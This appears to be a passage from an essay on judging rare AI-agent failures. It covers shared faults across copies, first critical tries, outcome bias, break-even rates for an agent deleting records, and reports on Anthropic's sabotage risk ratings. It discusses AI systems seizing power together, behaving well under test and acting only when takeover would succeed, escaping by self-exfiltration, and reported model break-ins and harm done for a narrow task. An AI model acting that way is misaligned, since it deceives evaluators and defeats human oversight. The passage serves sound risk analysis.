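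A clean record can't rule out a shared fault. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI each run one errand a night for 100 nights, and a shared fault has a 0.1% chance each night of making them all fail. There is about a 90% chance that all 100,000 errands succeed. Anyone who then treated the errands as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in 100,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000.

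The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a much larger version of this risk in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Many AI agents might seize power at about the same time without communicating, because a war or natural disaster had given all of them a better chance of succeeding. One agent's visible attempt could also prompt the others. The danger depends partly on timing, since people may be able to deal with one escaped agent before another escapes six months later, but may not have time if the second escapes within days.

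### The first critical try

A *first critical try* is the first occasion on which a failure would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to the first time an AI system could take over from humanity if it tried. The company's move is a small-scale example. The dispute is about how much people can infer about the critical occasion from evidence gathered on safer ones.

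Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superhuman AI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that testing often reveals too little about the real event. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993 after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve, accumulated in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but a test in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

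A plan for correcting mistakes can also fail. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, and in 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections.

Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that a large problem contains many small ones on which people can practise. France could learn from losing a soldier, but it couldn't lose the war in 1940 and start again with better fortifications. Similarly, the company can rerun the simulated choice a million times without once attempting the real move.

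These cases show that capable, careful people can fail on a first attempt, but not how often, since all the cases are failures. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones. He also notes that irreversibility by itself implies nothing about probability. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. People can also learn from failures that aren't final, for example by catching AI systems that try to take over and fail.

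People trust a bottle of water because they have drunk from billions of similar ones. Each new bottle differs from those in countless ways, such as its position on the shelf, but nobody thinks these differences matter. Yudkowsky's observation that real conditions never exactly match the tests is also true of water bottles, so it is too general to settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about whether the particular differences between safe and critical occasions affect what the AI does.

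There is strong reason to think that a capable system with aims of its own would behave differently on critical occasions than on safe ones. If it wanted to take over, it would have good reason to behave well whenever an attempt would fail, and to make one only when it would succeed. The same feature that makes an occasion critical would then also trigger the attempt. A trustworthy system and a patient, untrustworthy one would be equally likely to behave well on a thousand safe occasions, so observing that behaviour wouldn't change the odds between them. Carlsmith considers the possibility that AI systems will work against attempts to learn about their motives particularly important, and his essay doesn't try to settle how likely that is.

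The objection holds only if the system can tell real opportunities from staged ones almost without error. Suppose it mistakes one staged opportunity in 1,000 for a real one, and acts on half of those it believes are real. Each test then has a 0.05% chance of exposing it. If an assessor starts with a 1% credence that the system is like this, 10,000 tests without harmful behavior lower the chance of disaster at the first real opportunity from 0.5% to about 0.003%. But a more capable system would probably make fewer mistakes, and one that waited for a cue testers can't produce would make none.

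People can also work to avoid having a critical try at all. Carlsmith thinks they should aim for a world in which no single AI system could take over even if it tried, though he thinks it is harder to prevent many systems from being able to do so together. For the company, this means keeping a separate second copy of the records that the agent can't reach, unlike PocketOS's backups.

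## From an estimated rate to a verdict on one action

Even if the company trusts its estimate of how often the storage agent deletes the records, it needs more than that rate to make two judgments. After a deletion, it may want to use the rate to judge whether the agent decided badly or was just unlucky. Before the next errand, it has to decide whether the agent may delete anything without asking.

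### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they shouldn't. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the result. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when things went well. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, who each judged both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of that study with 692 people, split into separate groups for good and bad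 outcomes. The outcome again affected the ratings.

This is a mistake only if the judge already knows the rate. The earlier assessor thought the storage agent was 10% likely to be reckless, meaning that it would delete records once in a hundred runs instead of once in a million. If the agent deletes them on its first errand, the assessor should become 99.9% sure that the higher rate is correct. But once a million reruns have established the rate for that context, one more deletion hardly changes the estimate, and an assessor who thinks much worse of the policy because of it is showing outcome bias.

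The estimated rate doesn't establish that deleting was wrong. An agent that deletes a folder in every rerun may be right every time, if nobody needs the contents. To judge the decision, the company has to ask what the agent knew or could easily have checked when it acted. If an agent deletes the customer records without looking at the retention rules, it has decided badly even if somebody later finds a backup.

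### Moral luck

Philosophers call the wider problem *moral luck*, after papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel presented in 1976. Nagel described a driver who has neglected to check his brakes and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as negligent but meets no child. Most people blame the first driver far more, although the two differ only in whether a child ran into the road, which neither controlled. Williams was more interested in a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and we would think less of him if he didn't.

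In Nagel's example, luck affects what happens after the driver has neglected the brakes. With a language model, luck also affects the decision itself. Two copies of the storage agent with the same weights, settings and context can draw different random numbers, so one archives the records while the other deletes them. Both copies have the same policy, so any fault in one is also in the other. A company that retired the copy that deleted the records and kept the other would face the same risk as before.

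The main argument for judging the policy also applies to good conduct. The research model that broke off its attack did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point, so its policy deserves little credit for stopping, even though the target benefited.

Nagel also pointed out that people are lucky or unlucky in the situations they face. A policy that deletes records whenever it can't read the retention rules won't show this fault as long as the rules stay readable. Testers can remove some of this luck by comparing policies in the same set of situations.

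The objection is that customers lost their records because of this one deletion, and it doesn't help them that the same policy would have archived the records in 999,999 other runs. I think most people would side with the customers, and in many cases courts would too, since someone who carries on an unusually dangerous activity often has to pay for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. A low rate can help to show that the company was careful when it deployed the agent, but it doesn't cancel what the company owes the people it harmed.

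Rarity is an even weaker excuse for a developer whose agent runs at a large scale, because the developer should expect some deletions even if each one is very unlikely. It can foresee that there will be victims without knowing who they will be.

### The break-even rate

Looking ahead, the company needs to compare the rate with what is at stake. Say that deleting a folder now gains it 10,000 dollars compared with leaving the folder alone, and that wrongly deleting the customer records costs 50 million. If $G$ is the gain, $C$ the cost and $p$ the probability of a wrong deletion, letting the agent delete is worth $G - pC$ on average. This is positive when

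$$p < \frac{G}{C} = \frac{10{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

Bounding the rate at that level takes about 15,000 harmless runs, by the rule of three. A thousand simulated copies would finish them in 75 minutes at five minutes a run.

But the company usually has another option, which is to make the agent ask someone first. Suppose this costs 100 dollars of an employee's time and the employee catches every mistake. The company then gets the gain either way, so the gain drops out of the comparison. Acting without asking is better only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of asking:

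$$p < \frac{100}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Bounding the rate at that level takes about 1.5 million harmless runs, or just over five days with the same thousand copies.

| Rate of wrong deletions | Average result of deleting without asking | Average result of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −40,000 | +9,890 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +5,000 | +9,899 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +9,950 | +9,900 |

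The 1-in-5,000 figure therefore matters only when nobody is available to ask. An agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is well within that limit, but letting it act alone still wastes almost half of the possible gain.

If the employee overlooks a share $m$ of wrong deletions, the threshold becomes $100/((1-m)C)$. Missing half of them raises it only to 4 in a million. An employee who approves every request out of habit provides no protection, so the company spends 100 dollars and still faces the 1 in 5,000 risk.

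The run counts are cautious in one respect, because the average cost depends on the company's mean estimate of the rate, which is lower than the 95% bound. With a uniform prior, that mean is $1/(N+2)$ after $N$ harmless runs, so about 5,000 runs would be enough for the first threshold.

They make no allowance for what the simulation leaves out. In the earlier example, the company gave a 1% chance to some unidentified trigger that makes the agent delete the records half the time. That alone creates an expected loss of 250,000 dollars, for a gain of 10,000, and reruns without the trigger can't reduce it. To get the chance of deletion below 1 in 5,000, the company would have to put the chance of such a trigger below 1 in 2,500. To get it below 2 in a million, the chance of a trigger would have to be below 1 in 250,000, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence in a simulator.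 An employee who looks at the folder may well catch the mistake, whatever triggered it.

### What waiting is worth

If the company archives the records now, it can still delete them next week, but it can't undo a deletion. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping such an option open has value in itself. Their example was developing wild land, which the owner may later learn was worth more untouched.

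Suppose an audit next week will establish whether the company needs the records, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it does, and waiting costs 500 dollars in storage fees. Deleting now is worth 5,000 on average. If the company waits, it will delete the records only if the audit clears them, which is worth

$$0.9999 \times 10{,}000 - 500 = 9{,}499.$$

Waiting and then ignoring the audit would be worth 4,500. Economists call the difference of 4,999 *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to use information that arrives later. In this example it equals $p(C-G)$, the loss avoided minus the gain forgone in the rare case that the company needs the records.

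The calculation does not assume that the company dislikes risk. An irreversible step can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake because the company could make a better-informed choice by waiting a week. Waiting has no such value if no new information will arrive or if nobody would act on it.

Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a full disk at midnight would destroy incoming orders. Moving files to a recycle bin may not help, since they still take up the space the agent was supposed to free. For an ordinary folder of customer records, though, thirty days of storage costs very little compared with even a small chance of losing 50 million dollars.

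### Averages and a choice made once

These sums average two results, but on any one night the company either gains 10,000 dollars or loses nearly 50 million. It is not obvious why the average should determine the choice.

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson wrote about offering a colleague a coin toss that would win 200 dollars or lose 100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A hundred tosses gain 5,000 dollars on average and leave the player behind only about once in 2,300 series. Samuelson still called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy, at least for someone who would refuse the single toss at any level of wealth the series might bring. After 99 tosses, such a person faces a single toss and should refuse it. That makes the 99th toss the last, so they should refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. Adding tosses makes an overall loss less likely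 but raises the most the player can lose, here to 10,000 dollars.

The psychologist Lola Lopes defended the colleague in 1981. She argued that an expected value describes the long run, and that someone who will play only once can reasonably care more about the chance of coming out ahead.

This reasoning gives an alarming result for the storage agent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, deleting without asking comes out ahead 99.9% of the time but loses 40,000 dollars on average. Judging actions mainly by their likely result would permit almost any rare catastrophe. However, Lopes's point about the short run can also support caution, because a bankrupt company can't recover its losses on later errands.

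The usual reply to Lopes justifies averaging even for a single choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some quantity, called utility. Utility needn't be proportional to money. If the company is worth 51 million dollars and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, losing 50 million lowers its utility by far more than fifty times as much as losing one million. Its break-even rate then falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 20,000, which takes 60,000 harmless runs to meet instead of 15,000.

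I would have guessed a factor larger than four for a loss that nearly ruins the company. OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, so an error in the estimated rate could easily matter more than the company's attitude to risk.

A simpler reply for AI agents is that a deployed policy makes the same choice many times. If 10,000 companies each send the agent on 35 errands a year, it makes the choice 350,000 times. At 1 wrong deletion in 10,000, they should expect about 35 such losses a year, usually between 23 and 47. Together they gain 3.5 billion dollars and lose about 1.75 billion. For a developer or insurer that bears all the losses, the average is close to what will happen.

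This works only if the copies fail more or less independently, which they won't if they all share a fault. Somebody also has to pool the losses through insurance or compensation. Otherwise, 35 companies lose 50 million dollars each while the others keep their gains. Repetition also doesn't make any one company safer. At the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000, a company that sends the agent on 350 errands over ten years has a 6.8% chance of losing the records at least once. If the first loss would close the company, the relevant figure is the risk over the whole ten years.

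### Targets in numbers and ratings in words

American and European rules for large aircraft limit how often a system failure may occur, depending on its severity: about once in 100,000 flight hours if it significantly reduces safety margins, once in 10 million if it could kill a few people, and once in a billion if it is catastrophic. Regulators based the catastrophic limit on the accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once in a million hours and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together, then divided it among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

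Besides relying on that number, the rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. For software, regulators require developers to follow stricter procedures the more damage a fault could do. They don't ask for a failure probability because they have no accepted way to estimate one. By these standards, an agent with unchecked access to the only copy of the records would be unacceptable even with a very low measured failure rate.

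AI developers have no comparable accident record for catastrophes, and Anthropic rates the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal review team and METR both agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

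In the full document, Anthropic (2025) explains that it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. Much of its confidence came from the weaknesses of Opus 4, which often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes and was bad at hiding what it was doing. When testers asked it to plan sabotage rare enough to escape spot checks but frequent enough to happen at least once, it did extremely poorly under the most realistic conditions. Anthropic took this as strong reassurance about long, careful schemes but weaker reassurance about one-off actions. An agent can issue a delete command in a single tool call without working for long or hiding what it is doing.

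The wording then barely changed as the models improved. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable, staff used it with less supervision, and the company had found errors in its own training, monitoring and security. The update quantifies the harm in question, for example as an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but gives no probability that a model will cause such an increase. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (2026) at first described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, and the company corrected the summary in June.

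Such words are of little use to readers. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent once asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. For rare events the range could be much wider, since people might describe both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million as "very low".

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including the break-ins during security exercises, which it had disclosed on 30 July. According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious word because it had become less certain. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the risk if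 the argument is sound stayed about the same, but the probability that the argument is sound fell.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and notes that the company had described the last two before. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview would sometimes misbehave to finish a difficult task, and had judged that this didn't significantly raise the risk.

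The incidents would have been hard to turn into a rate anyway. Anthropic found the first three in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, or about one in 47,000. A later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents of that severity, or one in 120 million. In AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, the rate was nine in 43. These figures are all correct, but they have different denominators, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

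The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating in *Anthropic Risk Report* because so much could be wrong with the argument. Anthropic argues partly that it would notice its models behaving badly, but Mowshowitz objected that it had missed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called the catastrophic risk from these models low, but it concerns AI systems speeding up AI research.

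Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and judges that catastrophic harm of either kind from internal use is likely to be mitigated. For reversible threats, as Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a model would have to think about the harmful plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. That is a good defence if people can still undo what the model did. For irreversible threats, the report concentrates on a model copying itself out of the company or running inside it without permission, and Anthropic expects to detect and contain both. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping or count on limiting the damage afterwards.
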